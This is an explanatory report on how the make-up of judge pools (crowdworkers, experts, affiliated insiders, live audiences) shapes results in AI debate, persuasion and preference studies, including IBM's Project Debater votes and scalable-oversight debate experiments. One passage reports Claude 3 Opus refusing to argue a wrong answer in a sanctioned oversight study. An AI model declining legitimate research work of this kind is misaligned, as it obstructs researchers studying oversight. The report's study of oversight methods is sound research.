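# Who Judges AI: Audience Composition and Affiliation Bias in Studies of AI Debate, Persuasion and Preference

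## Who judges AI, and what they are asked to judge

Researchers often evaluate artificial intelligence using people's responses to it. Participants may pick the better of two chatbot answers, read a debate between two AI systems and name the winner, or report their political opinions after discussing politics with a chatbot. The results depend on the people as well as the AI. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed a public collection of paired AI answers on which both crowdworkers (people who do paid tasks through an online platform) and screened experts had voted. Even where each group was unanimous, the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs.

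In this report, a judge is anyone whose verdict, rating or change of opinion a study uses as data. The judge pool is the group from which the researchers drew their judges, and the target population is the people to whom they mean the result to apply. The two are rarely the same. Developers also use human verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what the raters liked, so if raters consistently make the same mistake, the model can learn it. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda on human supervision from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives several reasons to expect such mistakes, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

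### Accuracy, persuasion and preference

Some studies, including most experiments on AI debate, ask judges questions whose right answers the researchers know but the judges do not. The score is the share of verdicts that are correct, so with two options, guessing would score about 50%.

In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. The paper gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed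 everything that bears on the choice, but only needs to follow the one line of argument that the debaters end up disputing as they look for holes in each other's case.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training a model to win debates also trains it to be honest. Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical claim. Whether it holds depends partly on the judge, because a lie that one audience sees through may persuade another.

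To learn whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the adviser before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, established this baseline and assigned the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser is right only about half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where one person rates the output of one model and may be unable to check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the same even split by running consultancies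 for both the right and the wrong answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) warn in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would never have endorsed. If the adviser is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, and a debate that brings judges to 70% comfortably beats plain trust. If the adviser instead picks its own side and is right three times in four, plain trust scores 75% and the same debate result is worse. A debate result therefore means little unless one knows whether the adviser in the comparison chose its side or was assigned it.

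Other studies have no answer key because they measure changes in opinion. A persuasion effect is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. If two groups start with similar ratings, and the group that heard the arguments ends with an average of 58 while the control group ends with 50, the persuasion effect is 8 points. The control group is needed because people's ratings can change between the first and second rating even if they hear no arguments.

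Many studies of "persuasiveness" measure something looser than whether an argument changes people's minds. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of AI-written arguments, showed crowdworkers a post and two replies to it, and asked which reply was more likely to change the mind of the person who held the opinion. The workers were predicting someone else's reaction, and their predictions tended to match their own views. In the 42 cases where a worker agreed with only one of the two replies, the worker picked that reply as the more persuasive 37 times. A reply could score high on such a question without persuading anyone.

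Preference is the simplest judgment to collect. Judges see two outputs side by side and say which they prefer, and researchers report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a given model's output. Ignoring ties, a win rate of 50% means parity. A win rate is a poor guide to truth when judges cannot check what they read. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) says that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness". A win rate can also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, distinguishes ratings of a text's quality from tests of whether it serves its purpose. It describes the tests as more valuable but much less common.

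Calling a study a "debate" does not specify which of these it measured. When two AI systems argue about who committed the crime in a detective story, the verdict is right or wrong. A vote after a debate about whether a government should raise a tax can show how many people changed their minds or which speaker they enjoyed, but not who was right.

### The right judges for each question

The right judges for a chatbot that answers medical questions depend on what the study is meant to test. If it tests whether people can supervise an AI that knows more medicine than they do, the judges should be people who cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one unaided. Doctors could mark the answers without the debate, so their role should be to check afterwards which judges were right. If the study tests whether the chatbot could talk people out of a vaccination, the judges should be people who face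 that decision, including those who already lean one way. If it tests which of two versions patients would rather use, the judges should be patients. Using doctors as judges in either of these last two studies would distort the results.

Researchers go to some trouble to ensure that judges don't already know the answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call the design "sandwiching", after a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who mark the result. They left out two of their ten participants for doing too well without help. Michael and his co-authors hid the text under discussion from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*,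 wrote questions on scientific developments that few members of the public have heard of.

The test fails if the judges know more than they are supposed to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed earlier data in which people helped by a chatbot had done better than either the chatbot or people without help. They concluded that part of the success probably came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the chatbot does not.

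### Where judges come from

Crowdworkers are the easiest judges to recruit. A researcher posts a task on a platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and registered users choose whether to take it. They are therefore an opt-in panel rather than a random sample of a population, and the researcher narrows the panel with filters. Carro and her co-authors admitted Prolific users whose first language was English and who had an approval rate of 95%, meaning that clients had accepted that share of their past submissions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, required fluent English and a rate of 100%, and paid $4.50 for about fifteen minutes' work, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Filtering by approval rate screens out careless workers, but it does not measure what the remaining workers know about mirror life or tax policy.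 Some researchers leave the whole process to a company. Bowman's team had the data-labelling firm Surge AI handle qualification, training and payment.

The research that Gehrmann et al. survey suggests that crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk rely more on a text's form than on its content, and that the same task can give different results on different days of the week.

Domain experts have professional or tested knowledge of the subject. Researchers recruit them through their occupations or by screening a larger pool with an examination, and usually get fewer of them and pay more. Experts are valuable when fluent text hides errors. Gehrmann and colleagues report that non-experts' ratings have often led to mistaken claims of superhuman performance in cases where experts correctly spotted the errors. Experts and non-experts also differ on nontechnical subjects. *When Large Language Models are Reliable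 for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that some crowdworkers read certain replies to troubled people as dismissive while others read them as validating, but no two experts disagreed in this way over the same conversations.

Self-selected users visit a public website without being recruited, ask their own questions and vote on the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Their real questions are a considerable advantage over ones invented by a researcher. But the site's operators do not choose who votes or how often, so an enthusiast who votes every evening has more influence than a person who tried the site once.

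An event audience is the people who vote on a live debate, whether they watch in the hall or on a stream. Organisers recruit them through invitations, tickets and publicity, so who attends depends largely on interest in the topic or loyalty to a speaker.

Some judges are close to the work. An insider is near the project or the AI field, paid or not, such as a colleague from the next laboratory or a reader of the same forums. An affiliated judge has a tie to the developer or the study through employment, money or authorship. Researchers recruit both by asking around, which is quick and finds people who understand the instructions. The practice is common enough that it need not signal anything improper. Some of the human votes behind MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, came from the benchmark's own authors. Michael's team had 19 judges, all employees of New York University during the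 study, and six of them belonged to the research team.

### How a pool can mislead

The simplest problem is that the pool of judges differs from the target population. Suppose half the users of a coding assistant are professionals, who prefer its new version 70% of the time, and half are beginners, who prefer it 40% of the time. Among all users, the new version wins with 55%. In a pool that is 90% beginners, it loses with 43%. This happens without anyone judging badly, and hiring ten thousand more judges from the same pool would only make the 43% estimate more precise. The researcher has to change the mix of judges or weight their votes to match the users.

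A pool that matches the population can also reach wrong verdicts, because its members share an error. Liu and her co-authors found that rhetorical devices, such as needless jargon or sheer length, moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them, whether or not that debater was right. If the public has this weakness, a representative sample of the public has it too. Adding judges may make the majority verdict less accurate. If a misleading argument persuades 60% of people, a single judge is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent judges about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

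Milder forms of shared error limit what a panel is worth. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels made up of AI judges, gives the arithmetic, which applies to human votes as well. Let each of K judges err with probability ε, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the panel's error rate is then

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the judges are independent, ρ is zero, the bracket equals one, and the variance shrinks steadily as the panel grows. With a correlation of only 0.2, the bracket for 25 judges is 5.8, so they are equivalent to about four independent judges, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than five. Carro and her co-authors saw an extreme case among AI judges, in which every member of a panel was a copy of one model, most had received the same false belief, and majority voting preserved the mistake.

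Judges can share an error in this sense only when there is a correct answer. In a preference test, a taste that everyone shares is the finding rather than an error, unless the judges liked an answer only because they missed a falsehood in it. In a persuasion study, the researchers may want to measure how readily a whole population falls for a bad argument.

Finally, judges may have a stake in the outcome. Not every stake does harm, since the 50 cents that Liu's team paid for a correct verdict gave judges a reason to seek the truth. A stake does harm when it favours one side, as when an engineer rates her employer's model against a rival's. Affiliation bias is the part of a judge's verdict that is due to such a tie and not to knowledge or taste. These causes are hard to separate. The engineer probably knows more about language models than an outsider does, and she may like terse answers because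 engineers often do. If she favours her employer's model more than the public does, all three causes could contribute, and the difference between the model's win rate with her and with the public does not show how much each one matters. To isolate affiliation bias, a researcher needs outsiders who match her in knowledge and taste, or a way to keep her from knowing whose model she is rating.

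## Starting opinions and vote counting before a live audience

In 2012 IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to argue against a champion human debater in front of an audience. IBM computers had already beaten Garry Kasparov at chess and the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, both games whose rules determine the winner. A debate about public policy can't be scored against a list of correct answers, so IBM let the audience decide who won. The result depended on who attended, what they already thought and how the organisers counted their votes.

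*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu et al., 2021) describes how the machine searched some 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported its side, and added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, such as the warning that a ban can create a black market. It compared its opponent's speech with a list of anticipated claims, picked responses to the ones it detected, and used templates to arrange everything into paragraphs. The technology is old, and its results are no guide to current models, which can out-persuade expert humans in text conversations (Hackenburg et al., 2026), but the problems with the votes would be the same for any speaker.

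### Two debates in June 2018

On 18 June 2018 Debater argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's national debating champion of 2016. It then argued for wider use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater. Engadget's *IBM’s Project Debater is an AI that's ready to argue* describes the audience at IBM's San Francisco office as journalists and IBM employees. According to Cutter Consortium's *Making Good Points* (2018), a significant number of IBM researchers attended and rooted for the machine, which makes them affiliated judges. Ovadia also had ties to IBM, as she had spent some months as a practice opponent for the system, according to BBC News' *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*.

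News outlets disagreed about who won. New Atlas ran the headline *IBM AI wins debate against human champion*, The Jerusalem Post ran *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely*, and The Irish Times reported a score of one each. The audience had voted on several questions, and the outlets based their reports on different ones.

| What the audience judged | Space exploration | Telemedicine |
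|---|---|---|
| Better delivery | Ovadia | Zafrir, narrowly |
| More information | Debater | Debater |
| Moved people to their side | A tie or a win for Ovadia (reports differ) | Debater |

New Atlas based its headline on the vote about information. IBM Research's own announcement, *AI learns the art of debate*, also relied on that vote, and the only result it gave from the evening was that most of the audience thought the machine had enriched their knowledge more than Ovadia had. Axios' *IBM's AI can beat humans in an argument* (2018) called the space debate a wash on changed positions, whereas Cutter Consortium credited Ovadia with a win. Axios reported that nine undecided people moved to the machine's side in the telemedicine debate and none moved to Zafrir's. Nine people are weak evidence of a victory, especially with so many of the developer's staff in the room.

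BusinessDay's account does not fit the table at all. It said that the audience found the machine's arguments slightly less impressive than the human's in both debates. Accounts still differed in 2021, when Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* said that Debater had won one of the 2018 debates and almost tied the other, while a press release on Nature Asia said that it had yet to win a debate.

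### The preschool vote

The better-known contest took place on 11 February 2019 at Think, an IBM conference in San Francisco. Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships, opposed this. Scientific American puts the audience at about 800. *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes it as journalists, technology insiders and software engineers. This group was convenient to assemble at a technology conference, but it was not a representative sample of the people who use preschools or pay for them.

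John Donvan, moderator of the debate series Intelligence Squared U.S., explained its scoring method to Harris (2015) in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*. Audience members vote for, against or undecided before the speeches and again afterwards, and the side whose share rises more in percentage points wins. The organisers use the first vote as a baseline because people arrive with opinions, so a side can finish with most of the audience behind it and still lose.

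Debater argued for subsidies, which 79% of voters favoured before the debate, while 13% opposed them and 8% were undecided, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Afterwards support was 62% and opposition, as the technology site Synced reported, was 30%, which leaves 8% undecided, the same as before. Natarajan had therefore gained 17 points and Debater had lost 17. Government Technology, reprinting a local newspaper's report, said that only 416 people voted both times. If the percentages refer to them, the net movement was about 71 people.

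The figures show one net movement of 17 points, which appears as both a loss for Debater and a gain for Natarajan. VentureBeat misread this as 17% changing their minds on each side and called it an apparent draw.

The audience also said which speaker had better enriched their knowledge. Synced reports that almost 60% named the machine and 20% named Natarajan, while Government Technology mistakenly reports the reverse. Noam Slonim, who led the project, told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the machine scored higher on this question in almost all its debates with humans.

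Natarajan's strategy could easily explain why people learned more from Debater but moved towards him. He accepted the machine's facts and disputed what followed from them, according to a New Yorker article that Le Crosnier excerpts in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*. Someone could learn a lot about preschools from Debater and still agree with Natarajan that the money would do more good elsewhere.

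The New Yorker's writer also thought at first that Natarajan had won. After rewatching the debate, the writer noticed that Natarajan had never really rebutted the machine's main argument, that subsidies would pay for themselves and make society safer and more prosperous. The audience in the hall voted after hearing the speeches once.

### What a 17-point swing can mean

Slonim and colleagues point out that the starting split put the machine at a disadvantage. Only 21% of the audience did not already agree with Debater, so it could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. Even if Debater had won over everyone in the room, it would have gained only four points more than Natarajan did.

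The split also matters well below that ceiling. Suppose that the two speakers are equally persuasive, so that each converts the same share c of the people who began on the other side, and that the undecided stay undecided. Debater then gains 13c points from the opponents of subsidies and loses 79c points from the supporters:

support afterwards = 79 + 13c − 79c = 79 − 66c

opposition afterwards = 13 + 79c − 13c = 13 + 66c

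Setting support to the observed 62% gives c = 17/66, or about 26%. The same value gives 30% opposed, because the undecided share does not change. Among 416 voters, roughly 329 would have started in favour and 54 against. If 26% of each group switched sides, about 85 people would move to Natarajan and 14 to Debater, a net movement of 71 to Natarajan. Two equally good speakers could therefore have produced the result that newspapers reported as a human victory.

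They could also have been very unequal. The published totals give only the net movement, which many combinations of individual switches could produce. Suppose again that undecided voters stayed undecided. At one extreme, Debater converted nobody and Natarajan converted 17 of the 79 points that began against him, or 22% of his opponents. At the other, Debater converted all 13 points that began against it, while Natarajan converted 30 of the 79, or 38%. In the second case, Debater was by far the better persuader but lost by the same margin. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many people made each possible switch between the two votes.

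Because 79% of the audience started on Debater's side and 13% on Natarajan's, Debater could win under this rule only by converting a share of its opponents about six times as large as the share Natarajan converted of his. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Natarajan was more persuasive or the two were equally persuasive.

Some people may have changed their vote regardless of what they heard, so the movement was not necessarily all persuasion. If supporters and opponents switch this way at the same rate, more people leave the larger group than the smaller one, and the smaller side gains. The 26% in the calculation could include some of this switching, which a control group would have measured.

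### Other ways to score the same debate

The simplest alternative is to count only the final vote, and it mostly rewards the speaker who gets the popular side. Debater wins that count by 62% to 30%, but it led by 79% to 13% before the debate began. Natarajan would have needed a net shift of 33 points to tie, nearly twice what he achieved.

A fairer measure is the share of opponents each speaker converts, because it adjusts for one speaker having many more opponents than the other. It requires the individual ballots, though, and with a split like this one it rests on very few people. Only about 54 voters began on Natarajan's side, so a conversion rate of 26% among them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, even if they are a random sample of the population of interest. The two groups may also differ in how firmly they hold their views. The few who oppose a popular policy may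 have thought about it harder than the many who support it, or they may be contrarians. Persuasion experiments published in 2026 examine the effect of starting attitudes directly.

The organisers could also draw lots for the sides. This is fair to the speakers beforehand, but one of them still gets the advantage in any single debate. It is better to hold the debate twice, before similar audiences, and swap the sides. If the machine converts a share m of its opponents and the human converts a share h, then with the 2019 split the machine's net gain is 13m − 79h when it argues for subsidies and 79m − 13h when it argues against them. The two add up to 92(m − h), so the starting split no longer favours either speaker, and the total is positive only if the machine is the better persuader.

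The sum assumes that each speaker is equally persuasive on both sides. If that is false, for example because the case against subsidies is easier to make, the two debates still compare the machine and the human on the same side, but they give much more weight to how well each does on the unpopular side, where there are more people to convert.

None of this stops voters from gaming the first vote. Harris told Donvan that she and her friends would all start as undecided, whatever they thought, and then vote for the side they preferred. Each person who does this adds a full vote to her side's gain, whereas a supporter who votes honestly both times adds nothing. Donvan discouraged the practice and doubted that enough people did it to matter, though he agreed that it gave a voter more power. He may well be right about a hall of five or six hundred, but in the telemedicine debate, where nine undecided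 people made the difference, one group of friends could have produced the whole result.

Losing teams often complained to Donvan that the winners had stacked the audience, and he would reply that the same debate in another place could have gone the other way. This suggests repeating a debate before several audiences, which IBM did not do with the preschool motion. A finer scale would also help, because in a three-way vote a person who goes from strong to lukewarm support counts as unmoved. The 0-to-100 ratings that Hackenburg and colleagues collected would show that change.

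### The Cambridge Union, November 2019

Debater's next appearance also ended in a vote. On 21 November 2019 the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, considered the motion that AI will do more harm than good. Kahn (2019) reports in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* that members of the public had sent IBM more than 1,100 arguments during the preceding week. The machine sorted 570 of them as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, condensed each set into five themes, and delivered an opening case for each side. Two human teams argued the rest of the debate, with Natarajan on the team opposing the motion.

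The audience of 300 rejected the motion with 52.1% of the vote, by Kahn's figures. If everyone voted, that is a margin of about a dozen votes. The result could not measure the machine's skill, whatever the margin, because the machine argued for both sides. It also sometimes put arguments on the wrong side. Slonim acknowledged that it had used an argument about bias in AI as a point in AI's favour.

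### Rating speeches without knowing who wrote them

For their full evaluation, published in *Nature* in 2021, Slonim and colleagues had crowdworkers read transcripts on 78 motions instead of relying on these live events. They wrote that audience votes involve personal opinions and other influences that are hard to control, and that it is difficult to gather a large impartial audience even once, let alone for dozens of debates. They selected crowdworkers who had performed well on earlier tasks. All the researchers worked for IBM, but the crowdworkers did not know where any speech came from.

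In the first test, 15 crowdworkers rated each opening speech. They imagined themselves in a debate audience and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for supporting the topic. Each motion had up to nine speeches, presented in random order, which came from Debater, other automatic systems, arguments that humans had written or selected, and expert human debaters. Debater averaged 4.1, while a GPT-2 language model trained on speeches averaged 3.2. Debater scored higher than every other source except the human experts, who scored slightly but significantly higher than Debater.

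This design avoids the worst problems of the preschool vote. The machine and the experts argued the same side of the same motions, so neither had the more popular position, and a lopsided opinion on one motion could not decide the whole result. But the design did not measure persuasion. Readers also could not hear the speakers, and the 2018 audience had preferred the humans' delivery. Slonim and colleagues concede that using readers instead of a live audience is a compromise.

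The second test came closer to a debate. Twenty crowdworkers per motion read an opening speech by Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by Debater meant to answer the human. They rated whether the first speaker was giving a decent performance. The average rating was above the neutral 3 on 75 of the 78 motions, and on 50 it was 4 or more. To check that the readers were paying attention, the researchers also showed them sets of speeches in which Debater's second speech came from a debate on another subject. The readers rated those sets significantly lower.

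However, "decent" is a low standard, and no human expert took the same test for comparison. The exchange was also partly artificial because the expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another human, so Debater was never tested against an opponent responding to its own arguments.

Slonim and colleagues looked more closely at a separate set of 36 motions, using ratings from in-house annotators. Debater's speeches totaled an average of 1,496 words on the motions with the highest ratings and 793 on those with the lowest. The researchers attributed this to how much relevant material the system could find in its newspaper articles. That is plausible, but the annotators may also have given some credit for length alone, as the judges did in the debates that Liu and colleagues ran in 2026.

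## What debate judges know about the subject

Judges in most experiments on AI debate have a right answer to find, unlike the audiences that judged Project Debater. The knowledge gap is what the debaters know about a question that the judge does not. Researchers can estimate this gap by comparing the accuracy of judges who answer without help with that of people who have all the debaters' information.

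Knowing the subject is different from being good at judging, which takes patience and close reading. In the early human experiments, the judges always knew little about the questions, but the researchers moved from crowdworkers to people with much more practice at judging, and debate, which had been useless, became useful. The new judges may have contributed to this improvement, but so much else changed at the same time that the experiments cannot show how much they mattered.

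### Three ways to create a knowledge gap

The easiest way to make a judge know less than the debaters is to hide a text. The debaters read a story and the judge does not, so the judge has to rely on what the debaters report and quote. The judge can be as clever as the debaters, and the researchers know exactly what the judge is missing. But a well-chosen quotation can often supply the missing information, whereas a person supervising an AI that does advanced mathematics may see every line of a proof and still not understand it.

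Researchers can get closer to that situation by choosing judges who lack a skill. People who cannot program can see the same code as the debaters, but they need someone to explain what it does.

The remaining option is to hide nothing from the judge, pick unfamiliar questions and use debaters that are generally more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues did this by having the model Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific topics before non-experts. Such a gap in ability is hard to measure, and it doesn't guarantee that debate will help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, reports that debates between GPT-4 models did not help a weaker AI judge, Claude 2, on tests such as general-knowledge questions. The researchers suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments.

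A narrower measure of the gap, how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, may better predict when debate will help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The critic improved the AI judge's verdicts in the three pairings of models where it was clearly better than the judge by this measure. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equal and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairings also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairings of AI models are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently.

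### Crowdworkers and freelancers

The first human experiments in this line of research gave judges a text but too little time to read it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for one right and one wrong answer to each question and supported each with short quotations. A judge then had 90 seconds with the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

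The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. To qualify, they needed an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 5,000 tasks and a score above 90% on a short reading test. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or about $16 an hour at 65% accuracy. After each question, they learned whether their answer was correct. About one question in ten was a trap with an obvious answer, and the researchers dropped workers who kept failing these. None of the judges wrote arguments or worked on the study.

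Adding arguments to the quotations did not make judges more accurate. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The pattern was the same on the other questions. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading.

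*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, to test whether debate helps when the arguments answer each other, and also chose its judges more carefully. The study hired 32 of 144 applicants on the freelancing platform Upwork, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and then kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had five minutes per verdict and could abstain, and their bonuses rewarded confidence only when they were right. When the bonuses gave them little reason to abstain, they were correct 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations from it. The difference was small enough to be chance, so debate showed no benefit even with counter-arguments and better judges.

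### Student debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could question them between rounds. The debate continued until the judge was ready to decide, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and another was a Master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The other six belonged to the research team. Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but a leaderboard ranked them. They saw the right answer after each debate, and the team met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong.

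With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and stayed barely significant when the researchers allowed for the large differences between individual judges. The better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. With so few judges, replacing a handful could have moved the average by several percentage points.

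The judges also had unequal practice in the two formats. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancy in June, when many of the judges already had months of experience with debates. That experience may have made them better at judging consultancy, or they may have done worse because the format was new.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Practised judges were evidently not enough to preserve it. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

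### Judges trained for the job

Khan and colleagues did find an advantage with AI debaters, and their judges were not debaters or co-authors. They hired 30 fluent English speakers with strong reasoning skills through Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits judged 24 practice questions in the first week, seeing the right answers afterwards, and 24 harder questions without feedback in the second. The researchers kept 21 of them, dropping those who often disagreed with the rest or explained their verdicts poorly. They did not select on accuracy because real overseers may have no answer key, but ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order.

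The 21 judges then played a game that teaches people to state their confidence accurately, and spent five weeks on smaller experiments before the main test of 47 questions. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Each wrote 16 versions of every argument and submitted the one that another copy rated most persuasive. A program checked which quotations came from the story.

Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, but this figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 different questions, so the 28-point difference is less certain than the 10-point one. The researchers expected people who had read the whole story to score at least 89%. If that is about right, judges who had never seen the story did almost as well after debates as people who had read it would have.

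### Judges who could not program

In 2024 a group at New York University that included Michael, Bowman and Khan studied a skill gap between judges and AI debaters. Judges saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the output the function would produce. They could search the web but seldom did. The debaters were GPT-4 Turbo in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, which used harder problems. Each pilot had five judges, 10 debates and 10 consultancies. The judges, who came from Pareto, could not program but had judging experience from Khan's experiments.

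The group dropped the project because the models were bad at arguing dishonestly. On easy problems they could not argue competently for the wrong output, and on harder ones both debaters made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at deception. The researchers gave the dishonest debater a falsified step-by-step record of the code running, but this had little effect.

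Judges also did well with a single adviser, which the researchers took as a sign that the test was invalid rather than as evidence against debate. If an adviser arguing for the wrong answer can't mislead judges, adding an opponent to expose the lie can't make them more accurate. Khan and colleagues warn about an extreme case in which a model concedes whenever it has to defend the wrong answer, so judges score 100% however bad they are at judging. Current models can out-persuade expert humans, so the same design might work better now, although a model may still refuse to lie.

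### What changed between failure and success

The four completed experiments on QuALITY differ in almost every respect.

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 screened crowdworkers | 90 seconds, plus quotations | One argument per side | No gain over quotations alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes, plus quotations | Arguments and counter-arguments | No gain over quotations alone |
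| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers, who also debated | Quotations only | Open-ended, with questions from the judge | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained crowdworkers | Quotations only | Three rounds, with or without questions | 88%, against 78% with consultancy |

Michael and colleagues attribute their success to longer debates, questions from the judge and a wider knowledge gap. They don't list the judges among the differences from earlier work, although most of their judges were competitive debaters and the earlier judges were crowdworkers and freelancers.

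Later evidence weakens two of their explanations. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether judges could ask questions or only read a finished transcript. On length, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no change when the researchers removed the rebuttals. Length could still matter in a way these comparisons miss because, as Michael's team points out, a debater who may always face another reply has more reason not to lie.

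The wider gap is more plausible because judges who can skim the story need the debaters less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text, and infers that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of claims.

The baseline also changed, which makes the reversal look sharper than it was. The 2022 experiments compared debate with showing judges quotations chosen by both sides. The 2023 and 2024 experiments compared it with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Quotations from both sides might have helped judges more than that adviser did, even without arguments, so the headline results don't show how much the arguments added. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

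Some evidence suggests that the judges were not the deciding factor. Replacing crowdworkers with selected freelancers did not make the short debates work. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate and so could not practise, yet accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy brought no improvement. Unpractised judges can therefore benefit from debate, but the experiment did not test whether practised judges would benefit more. Hiding the story probably mattered more than changing the judges, but no experiment tested the two changes separately.

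### Testing the judges on the same debates

To isolate the judges' contribution, researchers would have to keep the debates fixed and change only who judges them. They would generate the transcripts once and draw judges at random from two or more pools. For medical questions, the pools could be a register of practising nurses and the general adult population. Researchers would then randomly assign each judge to read debates, read consultancies or answer from the question alone, so that every transcript received verdicts from every pool. The transcripts would have to be finished before judging began, because if judges could ask questions, the nurses' debates would differ from everyone else's.

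Comparing the pools' accuracy after debate would not be enough, because the nurses would know more to begin with. Let D be a pool's accuracy after debate and Q its accuracy from the question alone. The difference that matters is

(D − Q for nurses) − (D − Q for the public).

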